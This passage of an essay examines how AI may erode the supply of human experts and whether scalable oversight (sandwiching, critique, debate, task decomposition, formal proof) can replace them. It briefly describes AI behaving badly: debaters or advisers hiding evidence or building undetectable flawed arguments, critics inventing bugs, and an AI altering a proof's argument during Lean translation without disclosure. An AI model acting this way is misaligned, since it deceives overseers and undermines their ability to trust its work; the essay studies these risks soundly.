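The number of experts doesn't change for ten years, because everyone who becomes an expert in that time started before the cut. After that, only 50 people replace the 100 experts who retire each year. The loss would be the same if headcount stayed the same but half of the novices never learned the skill, and it would be harder to notice. The loss could also be larger, because some of the people training the next generation would lack the skill themselves, as in Ide's model.

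The evidence on hiring supports a smaller cut than half. If intake fell by a fifth, the occupation would have 2,300 experts after 20 years and 2,000 after 35. That may be enough experts, because AI could let each one oversee more work and they could retire later. But the amount of AI output that needs checking may grow much faster than the number of experts shrinks.

Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, calls the hidden loss "capability masking". Managers see plausible AI output and assume that the organisation can still do the work. The paper reviews existing research and doesn't measure how often this happens. McKinsey Quarterly reports a March 2026 survey of roughly 1,500 executives and senior talent leaders, in which nearly three times as many expected AI to increase entry-level hiring that year as expected a decrease. But a third of employers said AI had already reduced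 the tasks from which juniors learn. These results suggest that the hidden loss deserves at least as much attention as hiring.

### Subsidies, levies and contracts

Governments could pay part of the cost. Singapore refunds up to 90 percent of wages when firms provide certified training, according to Silicon Continent. In the fourth row of the first table, where training brings in $360,000 and costs $400,000 to start, a subsidy of a little over $40,000 per novice would keep firms training. But a government can't see which firms are close to stopping, so it also pays many that would have trained novices anyway. It also has to make sure that firms train the novices they employ. *Some Simple Economics of AGI (2026)* argues that as AI takes over the work that used to pay for early learning, novices will increasingly need time set aside for practice. A subsidy for employing juniors wouldn't give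 them that practice if they spent the time forwarding AI output.

A training levy charges every employer in an industry and gives the money to those that train, so firms that poach trained workers also contribute. Britain introduced such a system in 1964 and later abolished it. Critics had used Becker's theory to argue that a levy is unnecessary if trainees already pay for their training by accepting low wages. That objection is weaker if AI has taken over the work trainees did for those wages. Colombia requires larger firms to take a minimum number of apprentices or pay a fee for each one they don't take. Firms in highly skilled sectors there have been particularly reluctant to train because it costs them more, so law or software firms might resist a similar rule. Competitors could also share the costs voluntarily, as Garicano suggests, although each would be tempted to let the others pay.

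Afrouzi and colleagues would tax the profits from automating existing tasks and subsidise spending on new ones at the same rate. They warn against taxing AI in general, because this would also discourage the uses that create work for juniors. The two kinds of use are distinct in the model, but a tax office would find them hard to separate. If a firm used one AI system both to write routine code and to design new products, it would have an incentive to report all of that use as design, to avoid the tax and collect the subsidy.

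Longer contracts would address the problem of trained workers leaving. Kellogg Insight describes trainees agreeing to work for lower pay for an extended period after training, so that the firm could teach them quickly and recover the cost later. In 2003 Italy lengthened its apprenticeship contracts, allowed training on the job and set a minimum wage for apprentices. Albanese, Cappellari and Leonardi found that apprentices under the new rules were more likely to have a permanent job at the same firm five years later, mostly at large firms, and that their wages rose well beyond the end of the apprenticeship. But Italy changed several things at once, so the gain may not come from the longer contracts, and employers in 2003 could still get useful work out of apprentices.

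Trainees could instead pay for their own training, with loans if necessary. In both Ide's model and Garicano and Rayo's, the problem is that novices have no money, which loans would supply. Garicano told Epoch AI that private lenders rarely finance training because a lender can't repossess a trainee's skills, and an investor who owns a share of her future earnings can't make her work hard. Professional football is an exception, since a club can collect a transfer fee for a player it has trained. Governments can guarantee loans, and often do for students, but the graduate then carries the risk that AI will make her training worthless before she has repaid the loan.

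Rayo prefers to change what universities teach, so that graduates can already do more than AI alone when they start work. In the model's terms, students and taxpayers would then pay for the part of training that firms now have to give away. But AI keeps raising the level graduates have to reach, and some of what they need to know may be learnable only at work.

### Would higher pay for experts restore training?

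Some economists would reply that a shortage of experts corrects itself, because experts' pay rises, more people want to become experts, and novices accept worse terms to get there. Garicano and Rayo's model supports this up to a point. In the first table, raising an expert's value from $200,000 to $320,000 makes training profitable again with no change in AI's ability. Ide's model supports it less, because novices who already work for almost nothing have little more to offer the best experts, however valuable the training becomes.

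Even if pay rises in response to a shortage, timing is a problem. Suppose employers in the earlier example notice a shortage after 15 years, when the number of experts has fallen from 2,500 to 2,250, and immediately go back to hiring 100 novices a year. The first of these novices become experts in year 25, when only 1,750 experts are left. The number stays there for ten years because retirements match new arrivals. It returns to 2,500 only in year 50. Hiring more than 100 novices a year would speed up the recovery, but fewer experts would be available to teach them. Employers could avoid most of the shortage by looking ahead and training people before pay rises, but a firm that expects AI to improve for another ten years may reasonably doubt that it will need those people.

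Higher pay also works only if employers can recognise that they are short of real experts. If half of the novices never learn, 2,500 apparent experts will still be competing for jobs, and employers will have no obvious reason to raise pay. Employers would have to notice the mistakes their staff were missing and then find a way to tell the able half from the others.

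## When is it safe to let a skill die out?

A shortage of experts does harm only if somebody still needs what they know. People have dropped many skills after machines took over the work, and nobody misses most of them. One could therefore accept that the expert pipeline is shrinking and still deny that it matters, because overseers trained in the old way may turn out to be as unnecessary as engineers who can multiply with logarithm tables. History partly supports this objection, but the skills that people lost safely differ in several ways from the skill of judging an AI's work.

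### Skills that nobody misses

Before pocket calculators, engineers multiplied large numbers with printed logarithm tables. To multiply 237 by 48, they looked up the two logarithms (2.3747 and 1.6812), added them to get 4.0559, and looked up the number with that logarithm, about 11,370. A calculator gives the exact answer, 11,376, at once. Students still learn what a logarithm is because they need the idea elsewhere in mathematics, but they no longer learn to use the tables.

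In *Knowing Machines*, the sociologist MacKenzie describes the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, where "computer" was originally a job done by women, often with mechanical calculators. In 1944 the laboratory received punched-card machines to help model the implosion of a plutonium bomb. The physicists did not entirely trust the results, so a group of women spent weeks doing arithmetic on hand-operated calculators. Digital computers took over this kind of work in the following decade. People had kept the old skill in use while they were still learning how reliable the machines were.

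Early programmers wrote in assembly language, in which each instruction corresponds closely to one step of the processor. Today a program called a compiler produces those instructions from a more readable language, and most programmers can't read them. A few specialists still can, including people who write compilers or look for security holes, and there are enough of them to fix a faulty compiler.

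The comparison between AI coding agents and compilers is weak because a program already specifies what the computer must do, and the compiler only has to preserve that meaning. A request in English leaves many decisions open, so someone has to find out what the agent decided and whether it was right. Compilers also usually repeat the same mistake given the same program, so a single report can lead to a fix for everyone, whereas an agent may make a different mistake each time.

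There seem to be no careful studies of whether engineers or programmers lost anything useful along with these skills. The belief that they didn't comes mainly from the lack of complaints.

### The Navy and the stars

Naval officers used to find their position by measuring the height of stars above the horizon with a sextant. The US Navy's programme for training officers at civilian universities stopped teaching this in 2000, and the Naval Academy stopped in 2006, according to the Navy's own account, *Charting a New Course* (Arneson, 2015). The rear admiral in charge of training told Michigan Public (2016) that young officers needed the time to learn a complex electronic navigation system. The Academy resumed teaching sextant navigation in 2015.

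Popular accounts differ on the details. Laursen (2015), in *U.S. Navy Midshipmen Returning to the Sextant*, gives 1998 as the year the Academy stopped teaching celestial navigation. Electronic navigation can fail because of electrical faults, satellite malfunctions or cyber threats. Arneson points out that cyber threats are not the most likely cause, although news reports tended to present the revival as a defence against hackers. KSL's *Naval Academy reinstates celestial navigation* reports that fleet training ended in 2006 and returned for ships' navigators in 2011, so not all of the Navy went without the skill for fifteen years.

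None of these accounts describes a ship that got into trouble because nobody aboard could use a sextant. The Navy seems to have wanted a backup before it needed one, and it has not spent much time teaching celestial navigation. The Academy's course includes three hours on it, while the Navy's Surface Warfare School teaches it for 26 hours, including practice with a sextant, according to Ocean Navigator.

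Relearning was fairly easy because others had kept the skill. Harts, who commanded the destroyer USS Benfold in 2016, admits he was too rusty to teach it. But his ship was taking four students from the US Merchant Marine Academy, which had never stopped teaching the sextant. He challenged them and his own navigation crew to sail from Japan to Guam without GPS. On the first night, their estimated position was within five nautical miles of the GPS position, and they strayed at most four miles from their course on the 1,341-mile voyage. They used a pocket calculator for the arithmetic that earlier navigators had done by hand.

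### Fogbank

People often say the United States forgot how to make part of its own hydrogen bombs, a classified material code-named Fogbank. The material is used in the W76, a warhead that submarines carry. The government closed the production plant in the 1990s, then needed more Fogbank when it began refurbishing the warheads in 2000.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, investigated the delays that followed. In *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), it reported that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the weapons, had kept few records of the process, and that almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. The first refurbished warhead was a year late. NNSA spent $69 million on the problem: $22 million to fix production, $23 million to develop a substitute and $24 million to keep the assembly plant on standby.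 The $92 million figure sometimes cited counts the substitute twice.

NNSA denied that it had forgotten how to make Fogbank. In a statement reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it acknowledged only that retirements had made it harder to rebuild production. GAO also put much of the blame on management. The new plant opened about a year late, which matched the warhead's delay almost exactly. NNSA had interrupted trials at a small pilot plant to pay for other programmes, and had put off developing a substitute partly because it was confident it could make Fogbank again. With better management, NNSA might have relearned the process in time.

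The technical problem shows why written records may not be enough. The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* recounts a 2009 article from Los Alamos's journal. Staff reconstructed the process from historical records, and the new Fogbank came out purer than the old. But the warheads needed one of the old impurities, so the staff had to change the process to put it back. If the original workers didn't know the impurity mattered, even a careful interview would not have revealed that.

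### Knowledge that people can't write down

Years before these delays, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that designing a nuclear weapon takes know-how that people don't write down. If design stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, later designers would have to reinvent part of the technology. In the book version, MacKenzie reports that a new designer took about five years of learning beside senior colleagues to become useful. One designer tried to write a classified textbook but couldn't capture what he knew.

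The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the first American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, yet took four years to build a copy, slightly longer than the original project. Soviet scientists had to repeat most of the calculations and experiments. This suggests that a written description may not be enough to recover a skill, though some of the time went into building an industry to produce the plutonium.

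MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviewees had a reason to stress their own judgement, because many weapons designers opposed a ban on nuclear tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi also acknowledge limits to the argument. Later designers would know that the task was possible, they could learn some of the skills from related industries such as nuclear power, and a crude weapon might require less know-how. Other countries' first tests, up to the mid-1990s, also all seem to have worked.

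Their most relevant evidence for AI oversight concerns the three-year pause in testing that began in 1958. Designers relied more on computer models during the pause, and towards its end some of the senior staff who remembered the models' faults left. One interviewee recalled that "young folks really believe them if the old timers have left". When testing resumed, an explosion showed that the laboratories had severely underestimated how ageing affected many of the weapons.

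The United States has not held a full nuclear test since 1992. The Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works* describes how the weapons laboratories have trained a new generation with supercomputer simulations and underground experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. Senior managers at the laboratories still say that the weapons' reliability ultimately rests on expert judgement. This supports Bainbridge's view that an organization can replace lost practice if it is willing to pay. But without a full test, it is hard to know whether the new designers' judgement is as good as their predecessors'.

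### What separates the cases

Five conditions help explain why some of these losses were harmless and others weren't. The entries in the table are rough judgements.

| Skill | Is the replacement reliable? | Are failures obvious? | Is there an independent check? | Time to relearn | Does a higher skill depend on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using logarithm tables | Yes | Often | A rough estimate or another calculator | Hours | No |
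| Assembly language | Yes | Often | Testing the program | Months | Only for specialists |
| Navigating by the stars | Usually | If GPS goes blank, but not if it shows a false position | Radar and landmarks near land | Weeks | No |
| Making Fogbank | Nothing replaced it | Yes, in tests of the material | The same tests | Years | No |
| Judging weapon designs | Uncertain without full tests | No | Limited experiments | Five to ten years | Yes, looking after ageing weapons |

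The conditions affect each other, because being able to relearn a skill helps only if someone notices that the skill is needed. NNSA knew from problems with batches in 2007 that its Fogbank was bad, so the lost knowledge led to delay and expense. During the pause in testing, the designers had no such signal and didn't know they had anything to relearn.

A skill can also be worth keeping even when the machine hardly ever fails. Schools teach arithmetic to children who own calculators because pupils need a feel for numbers to learn algebra and to notice an absurd answer. But most people can safely lose a skill if a few others keep it well enough to teach it. The Merchant Marine Academy unintentionally preserved a skill for the Navy in this way.

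Under these conditions, the answer differs between AI tasks. Suppose a bank has an AI agent convert an old program into a newer programming language. The bank can catch most mistakes by running both versions on the same inputs and comparing the results. Somebody still has to choose the inputs carefully, or the comparison may miss a rule that applies only on 29 February. A programmer who knows both languages could relearn to convert code by hand in a few weeks or months, so it seems tolerable for this skill to become rare. The main danger is that beginners may have learned to read code by doing such conversions, in which case they would need other practice.

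When researchers judge whether safety tests show that a new AI system is fit for release, a mistaken conclusion can look just like a sound one, and the harm may appear only after release. If an AI makes the judgement, a second AI checking it may share its blind spots, and there is no equivalent of the machine-checked proofs that mathematicians can use. Researchers probably take years to learn this kind of judgement, and they need it to design the next tests and to decide how far to trust any AI that helps them. The AI's reliability is also hard to measure without people who can recognise its errors.

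The objection could therefore become correct for some of this work. If AI judgements about safety proved reliable against known outcomes over a long period, people might reasonably stop practising making such judgements themselves, as Los Alamos stopped calculating by hand. Until then, letting the skill die would remove one of the main ways to check whether AI can safely replace it.

### Go players after AlphaGo

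Machines can also make people better at a skill that the machines have mastered. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, comparing each with the move that a program stronger than any human would have chosen. The quality of professional play stayed roughly flat for 66 years, then rose after 2016 and 2017. Players also tried more moves never before played in the same position, and these new moves became more closely associated with good play.

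Shin and colleagues tested whether players had raised their scores by memorising the program's preferred moves, and found that memorisation alone did not explain the improvement. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) defends using a program as the judge, which may seem circular, on the grounds that a program stronger than any human can grade human moves with authority, while one that plays at a human level cannot. The grades may still slightly favour moves that only a program could follow up properly. There was also no group of professionals without access to AI, so the timing is the main evidence that AI caused the gain.

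*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) measures how strongly the parts of a position depend on each other, such as how much a fight in one corner affects the rest of the board. In professional games from 1980 to 2026, players sustained more tightly connected positions after AI arrived, closer to those in the programs' own games. This suggests that professionals learned to handle harder positions as well as copy good opening moves.

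The gains came with some loss of variety. Earlier research cited in the same paper found that players converged on fewer patterns. In online chess, *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) found that players who used more AI feedback collectively played a narrower range of openings. In *Mixture of Masters* (2026), 60 percent of the experts surveyed agreed that heavy reliance on AI had flattened chess players' styles. A similar convergence in a profession that oversees AI would make second opinions less useful, as the simulated panels of Chinese medical students suggested.

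Go professionals differ from most workers because tournament rules forbid them from using AI during games, so their income and reputation depend on unaided skill. They choose a move, see what happens and study the program's alternative afterwards, much as a junior lawyer learns from a marked-up draft. The program gives them quick and very accurate feedback on positions they have already thought about.

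A worker who delegates to AI has almost the opposite incentives. Her employer pays for the finished contract or program and usually doesn't care whether she could have produced it alone. If the AI is faster, working through the problem herself first slows her down, and she may never find out which of the AI's choices were wrong. Professional players also still have games to play because audiences want to watch people, but clients have no reason to prefer that a beginner review their contracts.

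## Can AI help people oversee work they could not do themselves?

If too few people learn to review contracts, those who remain could use a second AI to help them review the first AI's work, an approach called scalable oversight. If it works for people without expert training, it disproves premise 5 of the pipeline argument, that AI cannot supply the missing skill. In experiments, AI help has let people judge answers they couldn't judge alone, but some of the largest gains came when the AI told them facts that the researchers had hidden from them. Computer-checked proof does much better because nobody has to follow the reasoning, though someone still has to know whether the AI proved the right thing.

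### Why checking can be easier than doing

Finding the two prime numbers whose product is 8,633 takes a while by hand, but checking the answer, 89 and 97, takes one multiplication. Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it and still take a lot of work. Andrew Wiles needed years to find his 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and other mathematicians needed months to verify it, according to Anthropic's account of formalizing the theorem.

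People can sometimes check an AI's work with hardly any training. In one of the experiments in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), people recruited online inspected electronic products for defects with help from an AI. Those who saw explanations of its predictions overruled 79.1 percent of the wrong ones, compared with 65.8 percent for those who saw only the predictions. In the skin disease study, by contrast, explanations misled lay people. The results probably differ because a faultless product always looks the same, so the inspectors could compare each item with a reference picture, whereas no picture of a healthy mole settles every case.

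Work is hardest to check when nothing is wrong with it. To confirm that a contract contains no dangerous clause, a lawyer has to think of everything that might be dangerous, which takes much of the knowledge needed to write one.

### The sandwiching test

In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to test whether AI help can stand in for expertise. Researchers choose a task at which an AI is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people do or judge the work with the AI's help, and the experts take no part until they score the results at the end. If the ordinary people come close to the experts' performance, developers have some reason to use the same method later on tasks where no human is an expert.

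A fair test also needs scores for the people alone and the AI alone. Suppose the people get 50 percent right alone, the AI gets 75 percent alone, and together they get 70 percent. The AI has helped the people, but the combined answers are less accurate than the AI's own.

Bowman and colleagues ran an early test of this in 2022, in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. People answered exam questions from many subjects, and questions about stories too long to read in the time allowed, while chatting with an AI that was often wrong. They scored about ten percentage points higher than the AI alone and beat their own unaided scores by more than that, but remained well below expert level on the exam questions. This was encouraging because they used no special technique and just asked the AI to explain its answers. However, existing answer keys stood in for the experts,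 so the test depended on someone having already settled the right answers.

### Critique

In a more structured method, one model produces an answer, a second model (or the same one again) criticizes it by listing possible flaws, and a person decides which flaws are real. The person then only has to recognise each mistake once the model has pointed it out, rather than find it unaided.

In *Self-Critiquing Models for Assisting Human Evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues trained models to criticize short summaries, including some that people had written to mislead. Evaluators who saw the critiques found about 50 percent more flaws. They could read the original text with or without the critiques, so the critiques helped by directing their attention. Saunders and colleagues also found signs that a model may recognize a bad answer without being able to say what is wrong with it, which would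 leave the evaluator unaware of the flaw.

In 2024 McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. Contractors inserted bugs into programs and described them, and the researchers used these examples to train a critic. The critic caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code. For naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred its critiques to human ones 63 percent of the time. It also reported problems that didn't exist. Reviewers working with the critic caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones, so they helped mainly by removing false alarms. Because these reviewers could all program, the result is better evidence that AI helps competent reviewers than that it can replace them.

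### A debate, step by step

A critic that works alone may exaggerate with nobody to challenge it. In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge, and developers reward whichever one persuades her. Proponents hope that exposing a lie is easier than sustaining one, so the honest side usually wins.

Suppose an AI reports that a company's 400 offices spent $38.6 million last year, and a judge doesn't have time to add up the accounts. One debater defends the figure and the other says it is $300,000 too high. The judge asks both for totals by region. They agree on every region except the North, where the first says $9.8 million and the second says $9.5 million. She asks for the total for each northern office, and they differ only on Leeds. The second debater points to a $300,000 payment to a builder that appears twice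 in the Leeds accounts. The first replies that the builder did two jobs at the same price. The judge asks to see the two entries and finds the same invoice number on both, which settles the dispute without her having to check the rest of the accounts.

Even here she needed to know that two entries with the same invoice number usually mean someone entered a payment twice. A judge who didn't know that might have believed the story about two jobs. The method also relied on the total being a sum of separate parts, with the error in one of them. A dispute about whether the company should buy a rival is harder to narrow down to a single point.

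Theorists have also found that a dishonest debater can construct a long argument containing a mistake that neither side can find. The honest debater can tell that the conclusion is wrong but can't show the judge why. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) points to work on this problem by Brown-Cohen and colleagues. In 2024 they proved guarantees for one form of debate, and in 2025 they analysed the conditions under which debates that split a question into smaller ones hold up against such arguments. Whether arguments about law or medicine meet those conditions is a separate question.

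### What the debate experiments found

Michael and colleagues tested debate between people in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). The judges had to answer hard questions about a story they couldn't read, while the debaters could read it and quote from it. In a comparison setup called consultancy, other judges heard from a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Khan and colleagues used the same kind of question in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), but with AI debaters.

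A newer trial, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), used questions about ten scientific and technological discoveries that take specialist knowledge to judge, instead of questions about stories.

| Experiment | Judges | Comparison | Correct in the comparison | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People who couldn't read the story | A single adviser | 74% | 84% |
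| Khan and colleagues | People who couldn't read the story | No help | 60% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | Weaker AI models that couldn't read the story | No help | 48% | 76% |
| *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate* | People without specialist knowledge | Their own earlier answers | 41% | 58% |

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as a judge with one adviser, so comparing debate with a single adviser is realistic. But an AI that people would actually use isn't wrong half the time, and debate may add less when the adviser is usually right.

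Michael and colleagues also examined why judges made errors. When judges had a single adviser, about half of their errors came from the adviser hiding the relevant evidence, and a cleverer adviser would presumably hide it better. In debates, nearly half came from mistakes by the honest debater, which should become rarer as debaters improve. This difference is the best reason to expect debate to keep working with stronger AI, although that expectation extrapolates from a small experiment.

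### Hidden information or a real difference in skill?

In the experiments behind the first three rows of the table, the judges did not have the story they were asked about. Anyone able to read could have answered many of the questions with the story and enough time, so a debater could supply what the judges lacked by quoting the right sentence. Debate could similarly help a bank manager a lot if she hasn't read a 900-page loan file. But the problem that matters for the expert pipeline is a manager who has read the whole file and still doesn't understand it.

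Kenton and colleagues compared judges who lack information with judges who lack skill in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024). Weaker AI models judged stronger ones on nine sets of questions. Some relied on a text hidden from the judge, while others covered mathematics, science and logic, and the judge could see everything. Debate beat a single adviser assigned a side at random throughout. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate clearly helped when there was a hidden text, but the results were mixed when the judge was only less skilled. The judges were models, so people might do better, but these results are a reason not to treat the 88 percent in Khan's experiment as a measure of how well debate replaces expertise.

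The trial about discoveries is closer to the case of missing skill. The judges' accuracy rose by 16 percentage points, but they still got about two in five answers wrong. Chance alone would produce a rise that large less than 3 percent of the time. The figures compare judges with their own earlier answers, so they don't show whether a debate helped more than a good explanation would have. Accuracy on related questions rose from 51 to 58 percent, which could very easily be chance, though the paper describes it as a benefit that transfers. So the debates helped judges assess the claims being debated but may have taught them little about the subject. Judges who were very confident after a debate were more often right, which could help a company decide which judgements to send to an expert.

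Weaker AI models in the same trial did not improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reached a more favourable result with a different setup, in which the judge sees the problem and a proposed answer, and a critic argues about that answer. The judge's decisions are used to choose which answers to reward when training a stronger model, rather than to help a person find the truth. Nothing is hidden from the judge, so the gain can't come from hidden text. How well debate works may therefore depend a good deal on how researchers set up the judge's task, and the disagreement between the two papers is a reason not to settle on one protocol yet.

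### Breaking the work into parts

An AI can split an answer into pieces small enough for a person to check, instead of arguing about the whole answer. To review a 200-page safety report, a reviewer might have one model summarize each chapter and another check each summary against its chapter, then judge the report from the summaries. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes two related methods. In recursive reward modelling, trained models do part of the judging and people supervise those models. In process supervision, people or models grade each step of a model's reasoning instead of just its final answer. Process supervision has worked best in mathematics, where a reader can often tell whether a single step is right. Open-ended work by AI agents often has no steps that can be checked this way. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* says it is too early to rank debate and these methods.

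Splitting the work also hides inconsistencies between the pieces. Chapter 3 may depend on a pump running all night while chapter 11 depends on operators turning it off at ten, yet each chapter reads well on its own. Somebody who knows how the plant works would think to compare them.

Deciding how to divide the work seems to take expertise too. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) followed 20 professionals as they used AI. Experts more often split tasks up, steered the AI and reviewed its output critically. Novices more often copied and pasted, handed over the whole task and checked the output only superficially. The sample is too small to measure how common these patterns are, but it suggests that the people who most need these methods are the least likely to use them unprompted. A tool could split the work for them, but then the toolmaker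 would need the expertise.

### What happens as AI pulls further ahead

An oversight method that works on today's models might fail on much stronger ones. Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how an overseer's chance of success changes as the gap in ability between it and the model it oversees grows. They treated oversight as games between models of different ability and rated the models with Elo scores, the system used in chess. On the usual Elo scale, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as much.

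They also studied a chain in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. With a gap of 400 points in general ability, they estimated that oversight would succeed this often:

| Game | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of finding hidden enemies among the players | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor hidden in code | 10.0% |
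| Wargames | 9.4% |

Debate did best by far, but it succeeded only 51.7 percent of the time, and success rates fall further when the stronger system is more capable. These are games between language models, and a company could use several methods at once, so 51.7 percent is not an estimate of the chance of controlling a real system. The downward trend is more informative, because it means that a method that succeeds on sandwiching tests today needs further checks to show that it will work later.

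### When a computer checks the proof

Formal proof is different because checking a proof takes much less ability than writing one. In a proof assistant such as Lean, people or AI systems write mathematics precisely enough for a computer to verify every step. The verifying program is small and applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that it then hardly matters that AI tends to write nonsense, since "the proof checker will reject any invalid proof" and the AI must try again. He would rather have AI prove that its code is correct than have people review the code.

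The best example so far is the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of symmetry. About a hundred mathematicians proved it in some 15,000 pages. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a Lean version of about 43.1 million lines, which dozens of AI agents had written in 24 days under the direction of its staff, according to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026). They found many small slips in the published arguments and 34 problems that were more noteworthy. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key step in the classification. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) says that the proof was wrong but the theorem is true. Axiom's agents proved it another way.

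Mathematicians had relied on that argument for decades. Here the computer did better than fully qualified human reviewers, which is evidence that overseeing some work requires fewer experts.

The computer doesn't check whether the formal statement means what people think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematician's blog, gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* when *n* is at least 3 and all four are natural numbers. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. A mathematician who knows Lean would notice the error at once. *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) shows that Anthropic's formalization of the theorem avoids this error by requiring positive numbers.

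About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the classification theorem states. At a minute a line, a person could read them in about 93 hours, whereas the whole proof would take some 360 working years. But the reader would have to understand the 26 exceptional groups on the list. The Xena post says that in November 2026 its author had not yet met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully. It adds that the strongest evidence that they are right is that Axiom's agents proved the theorem from them.

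The check may also cover less than readers assume. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and Xena counts about 290 results that came with Lean code. In around 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that these main theorems were checked, but someone who saw the words "checked in Lean" could easily believe they were.

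### The Yang–Mills committee

OpenAI's proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, shows how much knowledge this remaining job can require. After the computer had confirmed the proof, five outside experts led by the physicist David Gross spent weeks checking whether "the theorem proved is the one announced". Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) report in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The experts wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them.

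No proof checker would have found that weakness, since a proof of a weaker theorem is still a valid proof. Lean also cannot check whether earlier work has been credited, and the committee concluded that OpenAI had not properly credited the work the construction is based on.

Refereeing such a proof line by line would take far more than five people. But these five had to know the subject well enough to say what would count as Yang–Mills theory and to invent tests for it, and very few people in the world do. A shortage of junior physicists wouldn't have affected this committee, but it might leave too few people qualified to serve on one in 2050.

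A formal proof may also confirm less of the written argument than people expect. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares OpenAI's written proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down with its Lean version and finds that the two don't correspond. An AI that translates a proof into Lean succeeds when Lean accepts the result, so it can change an argument that doesn't work without disclosing it. The theorem is still proved, but a student who learns from the written proof can't assume that Lean checked the argument she is reading. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can translate every possible text faithfully. That worst-case result is weak evidence of how often translations of ordinary papers go wrong, and their examples are more useful.

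### Who decides what to prove about software?

Before an AI can prove that a program does what its users want, somebody has to write down each of the many things they want. Mathematicians have less of this problem because they usually agree on which theorem they want. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. The usual objection to such proofs was that they took experts years, and the project largely removed that obstacle.

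The companies took the properties to prove from existing tests, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). These were fuzz tests, small programs that feed random input to a library to see whether it crashes. The project automatically converted the tests into formal statements, and Claude then proved that no input up to a certain size could cause a crash. So developers had in effect decided what to prove when they wrote the tests, perhaps years earlier and for another purpose. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed.

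This is a sensible start, but it limits the result. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs cover 239 entry points, inputs under 64 megabytes and a model of one type of computer. A library that never crashes can still give the wrong answer, and to rule that out, someone must specify the right answer. For a compression program in the Linux kernel, people had already done so in a published standard, written and debated long before Claude proved that the program follows it.

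Formal specifications are easy to get wrong. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used AI agents to audit CLEVER, a set of 161 programming problems with formal specifications, and judged 80 of the specifications, about half, arguably erroneous. The people who built CLEVER were competent and had accepted all of them, which suggests that writing correct specifications is harder than it sounds. AI agents helped find these possible errors, which suggests that people needn't do the checking alone.

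Companies that do this work report the same bottleneck. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026), writing for a verification firm, say that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficulty moves to choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions. Their firm has an interest in this claim because it sells that work. But Succinct, a verification customer, agrees in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*. Its engineers spent most of their time revising Claude's definitions until a person could read and audit them. In a technical review of an earlier verification of Succinct's software, Gunton found that it established strong security properties for some parts, but also described gaps that nobody had known about when Succinct announced the project.

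### Who checks the assistant?

One objection to all these methods is that a person who needs an AI's help to judge another AI has to trust the helper, and adding a third AI to check the helper only postpones the problem. Researchers also validate the methods against expert answers, so without experts they would lose the evidence that the methods work.

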